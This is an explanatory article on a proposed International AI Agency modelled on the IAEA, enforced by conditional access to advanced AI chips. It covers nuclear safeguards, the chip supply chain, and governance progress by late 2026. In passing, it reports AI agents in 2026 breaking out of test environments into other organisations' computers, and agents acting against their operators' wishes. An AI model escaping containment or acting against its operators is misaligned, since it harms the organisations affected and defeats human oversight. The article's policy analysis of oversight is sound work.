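# An International AI Agency Backed by Control of AI Chips

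## Background: nuclear safeguards, AI chips and export controls

An International AI Agency (IAIA) is a proposed intergovernmental body that would write safety and security standards for the most capable AI systems, check whether states and companies meet them, and help other countries share in the benefits of AI. It is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sets out the idea most fully. It pairs the agency with a treaty whose members would sell advanced AI chips in large numbers only to states found to meet the agency's standards.

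The proposal relies on a nuclear inspection system that is almost seventy years old and on a chip industry in which a few companies control the key steps in production.

### Compute and training runs

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. A developer produces a model through a training run, in which thousands of processors work through a vast body of text and other data, often for months, and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The developer pays for the training run once, and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

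Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second.

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times as much as its predecessor GPT-2. A single processor performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second without pause would need more than 600 years to do that. Ten thousand of them working together with no losses would need about 23 days. Real runs lose much time moving data between chips, which is why frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) has so far been trained in very large data centres. In September 2024, Belfield set 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, five times the GPT-4 figure, as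 the threshold for a training run larger than any before it. He wrote that if the trend held, a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing about 5 gigawatts.

Regulators took an interest in compute because they can know the planned size of a training run in advance, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but chips also have a practical advantage over data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. An essay from about 2023 in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, cites a point that OpenAI researchers had made in 2020, that a chip can do only so many operations per second and has to be made from physical materials that others can count and inspect.

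### How an advanced AI chip is made

Advanced AI chips are the latest generations of the data-centre processors that developers use to train frontier AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). When the Asterisk essay appeared, the usual models were Nvidia's A100 and H100, which cost $10,000 to $40,000 each. Some gaming chips calculate about as fast but exchange data with one another more slowly. This makes them less suitable for training runs, in which thousands of chips must constantly share results.

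Production begins with design, in which engineers lay out a chip's circuits using specialised software. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for AI chips. Google, also American, designs its own AI processors, called tensor processing units. The essay's claim that every company designing advanced chips is based in the United States was an overstatement, since Huawei in China designs AI processors too.

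Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, sends its designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC fabricates the chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that come largely from Japanese suppliers. It builds up the chips in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern in or deposit new material. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that can print with it. ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced plants, but the essay put the number of facilities worldwide that could produce advanced AI chips at fewer than two dozen.

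A processor of this kind needs memory that can supply it with data quickly enough. This is usually high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The last difficult step is packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a common base with very dense wiring between them. TSMC does much of this work as well, so the supply chain depends on Taiwan for two steps. Finished chips then go to server builders, resellers and cloud companies in many countries, so a chip may change hands many times even though few companies produce them.

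Belfield compares this concentration with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies. He takes the nuclear count from Doyle (2019) and the chip count from Sastry and colleagues (2024). The counts are not quite comparable, because one covers the makers of single products and the other covers the firms at a stage of production. But the difference is large enough to support his main inference, that a small group of governments (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) could control the supply of AI chips. They could do so without affecting most of the electronics trade, because advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end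 chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the estimate he cites.

Belfield expects the AI chip supply chain to stay about as concentrated as it is now for the foreseeable future, because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build and rivals have failed to break into it despite the high profits.

Governments already use this position through export controls, which are national rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China, and it depends on the other producing countries to restrict exports of the machines and materials used to make them.

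### The nuclear model

The IAEA's Statute opened for signature in October 1956, and the agency came into being in 1957. Under Article II, the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The promise of help attracted states that wanted reactors, and in return they had to accept inspection. Belfield counts 178 member states.

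Nuclear safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections used to check whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they covered only projects the agency had supported and other activities that the states concerned asked it to safeguard. A country that built its reactors without the agency's help did not have to accept them. Where safeguards did apply, inspectors had, on paper, access at all times to all relevant places, data and people.

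The early rules also tied the amount of inspection to a measured quantity, much as some AI laws now tie scrutiny to FLOP. The agency's 1965 safeguards system, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), an American research institute, measured nuclear material in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counted at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counted at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 4% came to 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90% to 810. Squaring the enrichment concentrated inspections on the material closest to being usable in a bomb. A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram had no routine inspections. One with between one and five had at most one inspection a year, and above 60 inspectors could visit at any time.

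The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, made safeguards general. States began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others to make them, and all other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, and Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Under Article X, any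 party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Article III matters most for the AI proposal. Its first paragraph obliges each non-nuclear-weapon State to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, including material it produced without outside help. The five nuclear-weapon States do not have this duty. The second paragraph prohibits every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon State for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty does not list this equipment, so a group of supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to agree on a list. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman.

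Belfield describes Article III of the NPT as a ban on exports to states "not determined to be compliant" with IAEA safeguards, and he models his chip treaty on that reading. The treaty text published by UNODA is narrower, requiring only that the exported material be under safeguards at its destination, not that the buyer be found compliant overall. Under a chip treaty like Belfield's, the agency would have to do more than the IAEA does under the NPT, because it would have to judge each state's overall compliance, and a large trade would depend on that judgment.

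The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), sets out the details of inspection. The American Society of International Law reprinted the May 1971 version, which came some fourteen years after the agency's founding, as *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971). The agreement's stated aim is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. It does not aim to physically prevent diversion.

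The method is bookkeeping. Each state divides its nuclear sites into accounting areas and keeps records of what enters, leaves and remains in each. The agency then checks those records with its own measurements, backed by seals and surveillance, and reports for each area how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. In the corrected text of 1972, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, there are also many concessions to the inspected state:

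- It may object to a particular inspector, though repeated refusals go to the agency's board.
- The agency may ask only for the minimum of information it needs, and must protect commercial secrets.
- Mining and ore processing lie outside the system.
- A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that its undertakings do not forbid, and the agency learns nothing classified about that use.

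Any inspector of data centres would meet the same demands, from companies guarding their model weights and from governments guarding military projects.

### What happens after a breach

The IAEA has limited power to punish states. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state still does nothing, the board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied through the agency. The General Conference of all members can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures have little effect on a country that no longer wants the agency's help. The agency must leave economic sanctions to the Security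 Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto.

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency can report a state without proof of a diversion if it cannot verify that none has taken place. A state therefore gains no legal protection by keeping inspectors out. The Security Council decides whether to penalize the state.

Iran has been through the procedure twice, with different results. In 2006 the board reported it for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal.

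The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iran had kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the agency could no longer verify the state of those facilities or the material in them. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access impossible. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), judged new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China could block them. Later that month the two countries vetoed a resolution on monitoring existing sanctions, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The veto stopped renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked breaches. Governments also disagree about whether the old sanctions are in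 force, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Western states say they restored the sanctions in 2025, but Russia and China say they had no right to do so.

The inspectors did their job in both cases, but the outcome depended on the attitude of the Security Council's permanent members towards Iran at the time. Under Article III of the NPT, by contrast, an exporting government can refuse to ship uranium or reactor parts without a Council vote, and no other country can veto its refusal. Belfield proposes that the countries that sell AI chips should likewise impose the penalty for unsafe AI development.

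## What an International AI Agency would do

### Origins of the proposal

Three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023 with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. The authority would stay out of national matters such as what an AI may say, and smaller projects would not need a licence or an audit.

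UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, called for a treaty to set up an AI safety agency, and Pope Francis called for a binding treaty on AI in general. None of them said how such a body would work. Baker (2024) noted in *International law and advanced AI* that the calls for binding rules had all been highly abstract.

Some researchers had already given up on a single agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for one had faded within a year, because AI raises too many different problems and involves too many different actors. It instead proposes a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping bodies. One might assess the science and another set standards, each with the members that suit its job, and some could start work without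 a treaty. The paper concedes that this arrangement tends to leave gaps, and that a government dissatisfied with one body can turn to a more sympathetic one.

Belfield's paper appeared six months later and returned to the idea of a single agency, but with a much narrower scope. It covers only the largest training runs, which Belfield expects to involve five to ten companies worldwide. That makes a single agency easier to imagine than one for all of AI, but the agency would not address discrimination, surveillance or most military uses of AI.

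He links four institutions:

- **Domestic regulation** of frontier AI, in each country where companies develop it.
- **The International AI Agency**, which would bring the national rules into line with each other and check that states and companies follow them.
- **The Secure Chips Agreement**, the chip treaty that would back up the agency.
- **A US-led allied development project**, in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models together.

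The development project is the most ambitious of the four, and Belfield compares it to the programme that produced the F-35 fighter. He ranks it against private and purely national projects on seven properties. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The agency could do its work without the project, whether companies or governments trained the models.

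### The national rules underneath

The agency could harmonise national rules on frontier AI only if governments regulated it at home. Belfield groups the requirements governments were introducing in 2024 under four duties, and suggests how each could become stricter as AI systems become more capable.

| Duty | First form | Stricter later form |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify the government of a planned run above the threshold | Submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval |
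| Security | Tell the government how the company protects its data centres and model weights | Meet a fixed security level |
| Data centres | Report large data centres and large cloud computing jobs for foreign customers | Supply anonymised usage reports, and eventually admit inspectors |
| Before release | Share the results of the company's own safety tests | Undergo independent tests, and eventually wait for permission to release |

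The first duty begins at Belfield's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which he would raise over time so that it still affects only a few systems. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, although Belfield writes that governments had all settled on about 10<sup>26</sup>. Even this basic number would therefore need negotiation.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, three times Belfield's threshold. It has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and in practice gets 40% of that speed out of them. Training will take about 87 days.

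The company notifies its national regulator well before it starts the training run and submits a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators write similar documents before they build a power plant. The safety case describes what the company expects the model to be able to do, what could go wrong, how the company will protect the weights and which tests it plans. Independent assessors then review it. In the strictest version of the rules, the company may not begin until the regulator approves, as with a rocket launch.

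The regulator also checks AI companies' security, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without training it. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels. A company at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels four and five are meant to stop states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three.

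During the training run, the data centre reports how heavily its chips are working without revealing what they compute. Auditors compare these reports with the company's notice. Heavy use without a matching notice could indicate a secret run, which the regulator would stop. Testers also examine the unfinished model at intervals to spot any dangerous ability before training ends.

When the model is complete, a government institute tests it again, either through controlled access or with the weights. The regulator can then allow the release or demand more tests, further training or tighter safeguards on use. It keeps watching for unexpected uses afterwards. For a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half the threshold, the company would not have to give notice, but the model would still be tested before release.

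The agency would write the standards that the regulator applies and later check that the regulator and the company had followed them, but it would have no part in approving the run. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could itself restrict deployment, whereas Belfield leaves that decision to national regulators. This should make the agency easier for governments to accept, but it also means the agency can be no stricter in practice than the regulators it relies on.

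By late 2026 the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, had moved away from binding rules. Belfield had counted on Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, which Stanciuc (2026) describes as voluntary in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

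On 16 October three American agencies issued ten recommended practices for handling AI agents that act against their operators' wishes. One practice, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. This closely resembles Belfield's first duty, except that the practices are voluntary and the company's own leadership decides whether to proceed.

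### Setting standards

Belfield gives the agency the same three tasks as the IAEA: setting standards, monitoring compliance and sharing benefits.

To set standards, the agency would first collect test methods, results and safety policies from national institutes and companies. It would then decide what a risk assessment must contain, which tests a finished model must undergo and how well a company must guard its models' weights. It would publish the standards for national regulators to put into their own rules.

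The hardest decision would be where to set the risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to train or release without extra protection. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Some companies already use a series of such thresholds, modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories. The agency could assign one of RAND's security levels to each threshold, so that a company would need stronger defences as its models became more dangerous.

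Belfield expects companies to support common standards because they don't want to supply the same information in a dozen formats, or repeat an expensive training run to satisfy a second regulator. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* (2026), a newsletter article on global AI governance, offers some evidence for this. It cites an International Chamber of Commerce report that differing national AI standards are already raising the cost of doing business. The article adds that firms that audit AI models want a globally recognised benchmark but do not have one. Companies that support a common standard may also want it to be lenient.

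### Monitoring and inspection

The agency could begin monitoring with public documents. It could compare the level of security a company has promised for its most capable models with what independent auditors found. It could also check whether the company notified the right government about a new model, shared its risk assessment and gave outside testers access. Belfield thinks this would be manageable because a new generation of frontier models arrives only every one to two years. Later, the agency would monitor chips remotely without revealing the content of a computation, and eventually it would send inspectors.

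*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks more closely at what information an AI agency might receive. The IAEA uses what states declare, what its own inspectors collect, and other sources, such as news reports and information that one state volunteers about another. Its strength is in comparing the three, since a false declaration has to match the other two to go unnoticed. The paper lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses for this purpose, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and discusses three in detail.

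She rated a database of open sources as the most feasible. The IAEA has one that automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. A version for AI could record model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission, though it would always be incomplete.

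Voluntary reporting was judged moderately feasible. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could also publish incident reports or list the outside audits they had taken part in, but they would choose what to disclose.

Krawec gave her lowest rating to the tool most like nuclear accounting, a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, including memory, networking and cooling equipment. Companies would submit the inventory confidentially, as states do with their nuclear declarations. No company has to submit one until a central body has the power to require it, so this tool could be introduced only after an agency is created. The agency could start using the other two tools with very little authority.

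The agency would then have to decide whether a company or a state had complied. Belfield says little about this step and does not describe a board, a voting rule or a right of appeal. He says the agency would monitor firms and data centres, but the chip treaty requires a verdict on whole states. He also does not specify what the agency would publish, though the nuclear precedent suggests it would report its compliance findings and keep the inventories secret.

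He is more definite about the limits of inspection. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters of chips, and might only open randomly chosen racks to check whether anybody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. He is cautious because American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Governments have accepted much more intrusive inspections elsewhere. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons treaty, can begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024).

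### Sharing access and benefits

Belfield wants the agency to have a dual mandate, as the IAEA does. It would spread the benefits of frontier AI and guard against its dangers. He suggests it could help countries train specialists and build computing infrastructure, and members could agree on joint projects for the public good. The agency would presumably receive requests from governments and contributions from richer members, decide which projects to support, and report how it spent the money.

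Baker proposes a more direct exchange. Participating states would get access to the most advanced AI systems for public services and economic development, and in return they would accept the agreement's restrictions, which might limit what they could develop themselves. Before the 2025 Paris summit, France's national AI commission had proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

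This is the least developed of the three tasks, though it may matter most to countries without an AI industry. Belfield doesn't give a budget or say how much access a compliant country would receive or who would provide it. The companies own the models, and the agency would have none of its own to share. The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that proposals for international governance have generally focused more on AI's dangers than on its benefits, and suggests this may be because countries of the Global South have had little part in writing them.

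### The five phases and their progress by late 2026

Belfield sets out five phases in which existing bodies gradually take on the agency's work. He does not expect governments to found the agency all at once.

**First evaluations.** National AI safety institutes were to test the next generation of models during 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4. They would assess whether a model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how well it could act on its own or do AI research. This phase has largely happened, but the institutes' access to models is not secure. Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the most advanced models, and companies often give it access before release. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers to stop doing so. Anthropic then prevented British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to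 LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

The former US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the latest name fits that order.

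CAISSI still contributes to testing. It worked with Scale AI to develop 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale tested on about 30 frontier models. The best of them answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had identified a possible dangerous use.

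CAISSI's position is less secure. It had stopped publishing its safety assessments and had no permanent director, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary of other reporting. Officials had also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Belfield's agency would rely on evidence from national institutes, and other governments may not trust the findings of an institute that answers to a president's staff.

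The **network of institutes** is the phase that has gone furthest. Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

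The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make different evaluators' results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities in a test, and keep records. The network plans to turn next to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

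In Belfield's view, such guidance becomes a standard once the institutes agree on the right steps for a test and their governments write those steps into domestic regulation. The institutes have begun to agree, but the guidance is advice to independent evaluators on how to measure a model. It doesn't specify what result would be too dangerous.

The plan left safeguards to be agreed at the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but this part of the plan has stalled. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they would work to identify thresholds of severe risk and have proposals ready for the French summit. Sixteen companies also promised to publish their own thresholds. Many of those companies have published their policies, but the French summit ended in February 2025 without governments agreeing on common thresholds.

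Much of the discussion has since moved to the United Nations. Belfield had expected the UN to take over some of the scientific reporting, and it now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country. Regroup Playbook describes how governments came to the General Assembly in September 2026 with competing proposals, from a UN convention to a set of global principles. They had not yet agreed on what kind of instrument they wanted or what thresholds to put in it.

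No international body monitors whether AI companies comply with their own policies or with government frameworks. Anyone can compare a company's conduct with its published policies, but only a government can tell whether the company followed a framework that is secret, as the American one was in September 2026. The closest thing to monitoring is a private arrangement in which some frontier companies have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff, but the companies can end it at any time.

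Trial audits and inspections of data centres have not begun, since there is no agency to conduct them. Belfield always regarded them as a distant goal, as full inspections were for the early IAEA.

Testing has therefore advanced much further than rule-making. Belfield proposed roughly this order, but he also expected national regulation to develop alongside the tests, and in the United States it has shrunk. Without that regulation, a regulator has no power to delay a release, even if the tests improve.

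### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics have attacked the comparison with the IAEA since 2023, and Belfield answers three of their arguments.

The first objection is that governments do not agree about the danger. When they founded the IAEA, everybody knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but experts still dispute whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. He adds that they need not settle the rest of that dispute in advance, because testing will show how dangerous each generation of models is.

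Events have partly proved him right. During 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. In September, almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly mentioned AI. In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

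But governments can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about what to do. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Tests cannot resolve this disagreement, because they measure what a model can do, not how much control a government should give up. Even after Hiroshima, as Baker points out, governments took more than ten years to get from their first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the IAEA's Statute. The objection is no longer very convincing as a claim that nobody sees the risk, but it is still a good reason to doubt that governments will create an agency soon.

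Another objection is that AI, unlike nuclear material, is software that people can copy and send anywhere. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at a Russian foreign ministry academy, calls verification "practically impossible" for this reason in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users and the ease with which developers can build AI into other systems.

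Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but says the process of making one is not. The training run he projects for 2030 would need tens of millions of chips. He compares the chips to uranium and the training run to enrichment, the slow industrial process that makes uranium usable in reactors or bombs.

This is a good answer to Kozyulin, who imagines an agency that follows AI wherever people use it, because Belfield's agency would only need to watch a small number of very large sites. But the answer covers a model only until its training ends. Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied, so a company can share or lose them and still have its model. Once a company publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, the agency can do nothing about that model. The security rules therefore matter as much to the scheme as the compute threshold does, and in 2024 no company met even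 the middle level of security. The answer also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need enormous training runs. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if they did not.

The last objection is that the IAEA has failed and so is a poor model. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it a considerable success at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Wasil's case studies of the IAEA and the OPCW show more mixed results. Whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme before IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation. Iran accepted extensive inspections under the 2015 deal, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but opposition in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria, blocked stronger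 action.

The inspectors did their technical work well in these cases, but they were weaker at finding what a state had hidden. A data centre that draws gigawatts of power should be harder to hide than a hall of centrifuges. The larger failures were again political, and the chip treaty is meant to bypass the Security Council. But the Iran deal is a warning for that treaty too, because the deal weakened when the United States withdrew, and the treaty would depend on American chips.

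## How access to chips would enforce the standards

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make AI chips would penalise unsafe AI development without waiting for the UN Security Council. They would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that meet the agency's safeguards, meaning its safety and security standards and the accompanying checks. A state could buy the chips for as long as it complied, an arrangement known as conditional access.

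The agreement would build on today's export controls. Those controls give a restricted country no set way to regain access, and Belfield wants to offer one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a different use of the same leverage. In discussing what should replace the US diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers, it suggested using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states".

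### The procedure

Suppose a country wants to import 100,000 advanced chips for a new data centre. Its government signs the agreement, writes the agency's safeguards into national law and starts tracking the advanced chips on its territory. The agency then checks whether the national regulator applies the rules and companies obey them. If it finds that they do, the exporting governments allow the sale, and the country can keep buying. Otherwise, those governments refuse large sales until the country has fixed the problems and the members have reassessed it.

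The exporting countries must also apply the safeguards at home, and Belfield at one point describes the agreement as a ban on members using their own chips for excessively risky training runs. He does not say who would refuse chips to the country that designs them.

The vaguest step is the middle one, where somebody decides whether a state is compliant. Belfield words the test in three ways. In his abstract, a buyer needs a system of frontier AI regulation that the agency has certified. In the main text, the buyer must be "determined to be compliant" with the agency's safeguards. In his table of phases, members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency at all. A country could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might have excellent laws that one of its companies has broken, or it might have no AI developers and so have seen no need to join the agency.

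Belfield also leaves unclear who would decide whether a country meets the standards. The abstract suggests the agency would, but elsewhere the agency only helps to monitor compliance, and reassessment is left to the participating states. If the agency's verdict binds exporters, the US government would have to let an international body decide whether Nvidia may sell to an American ally. If the verdict is only advice, exporters could supply a friendly country that had failed and refuse a rival that had passed. Buyers would notice this, and a government has little reason to spend money and political effort on regulating its AI companies unless it believes that compliance will get it the chips.

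The missing voting rule becomes more serious once a large trade depends on the vote. Chip buyers could outvote sellers under majority voting, while a consensus rule could let a single member protect a friendly country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which states coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Arrangement's control lists. Belfield also provides no appeal, which a country would badly want if it had already built the halls and power lines for a new data centre.

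### How many chips, and which ones

Belfield would restrict only "large quantities" of chips but doesn't say how many. At the chip speed in the earlier training example, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 5,000 about 19 months, and 100,000 29 days. So a limit of a few thousand chips would make a frontier training run impractical and still leave enough chips for a university or a hospital group.

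The limit would have to apply to a country's total stock of chips, because otherwise a dozen companies could each order a few thousand and pool them. Belfield refers to what a state may "accumulate". But a national total of a few thousand chips is very little for a large economy, which also needs them for inference. A higher limit would avoid restricting ordinary users, but it would also allow enough chips for a training run. The members would have to lower any limit as chips became faster.

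Belfield's proposal also leaves a gap for chips that a state already has. The IAEA's board can ask for the return of equipment supplied through the agency, but the proposal includes no such recall, so a state refused new chips would keep its existing ones. Belfield does suggest on-chip mechanisms that would slow or stop a chip unless its owner regularly received a new permission. A government might accept the risk of losing future deliveries but still balk at letting foreigners slow or shut down data centres it has already paid for.

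Companies from a state that is refused chips might also rent them in a country that complies. The host country's rules would cover their training runs, which would still serve the safety purpose, but the penalty would be much weaker. Belfield discusses reports on large cloud computing jobs for foreign customers but doesn't say whether the members would cut those customers off.

### What a cut-off state would lose

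The penalty depends on chips becoming outdated quickly. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile them because new generations overtake old ones within a few years or even months. A company therefore has to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier.

A state cut off from new chips might fall far behind within three years. Suppose the performance of leading clusters grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the state's whole fleet of chips equals one leading cluster when the members cut it off. The fleet would equal 40% of a leading cluster after one year, 16% after two (1 ÷ 2.5<sup>2</sup>), and about 6% after three. A training run that then takes the leader 87 days would take the state about 1,360 days, or nearly four years, and the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished. To still match a leading cluster after three years without buying more chips, the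 state would have needed the equivalent of almost 16 leading clusters on the day it was cut off.

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If clusters grew 1.5 times a year, the fleet would still equal 30% of a leading cluster after three years, which would handicap its owner but hardly exclude it. Clusters grow partly because companies buy more chips, and that growth would slow if companies ran short of money or electricity, even if chips kept improving.

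However, the frozen fleet can still run every model the state has and any model with published weights. It can also train new models. With the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, it can repeat the 87-day run about four times a year. Belfield's rising threshold would eventually stop covering such a run, but a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as capable of doing so in 2029.

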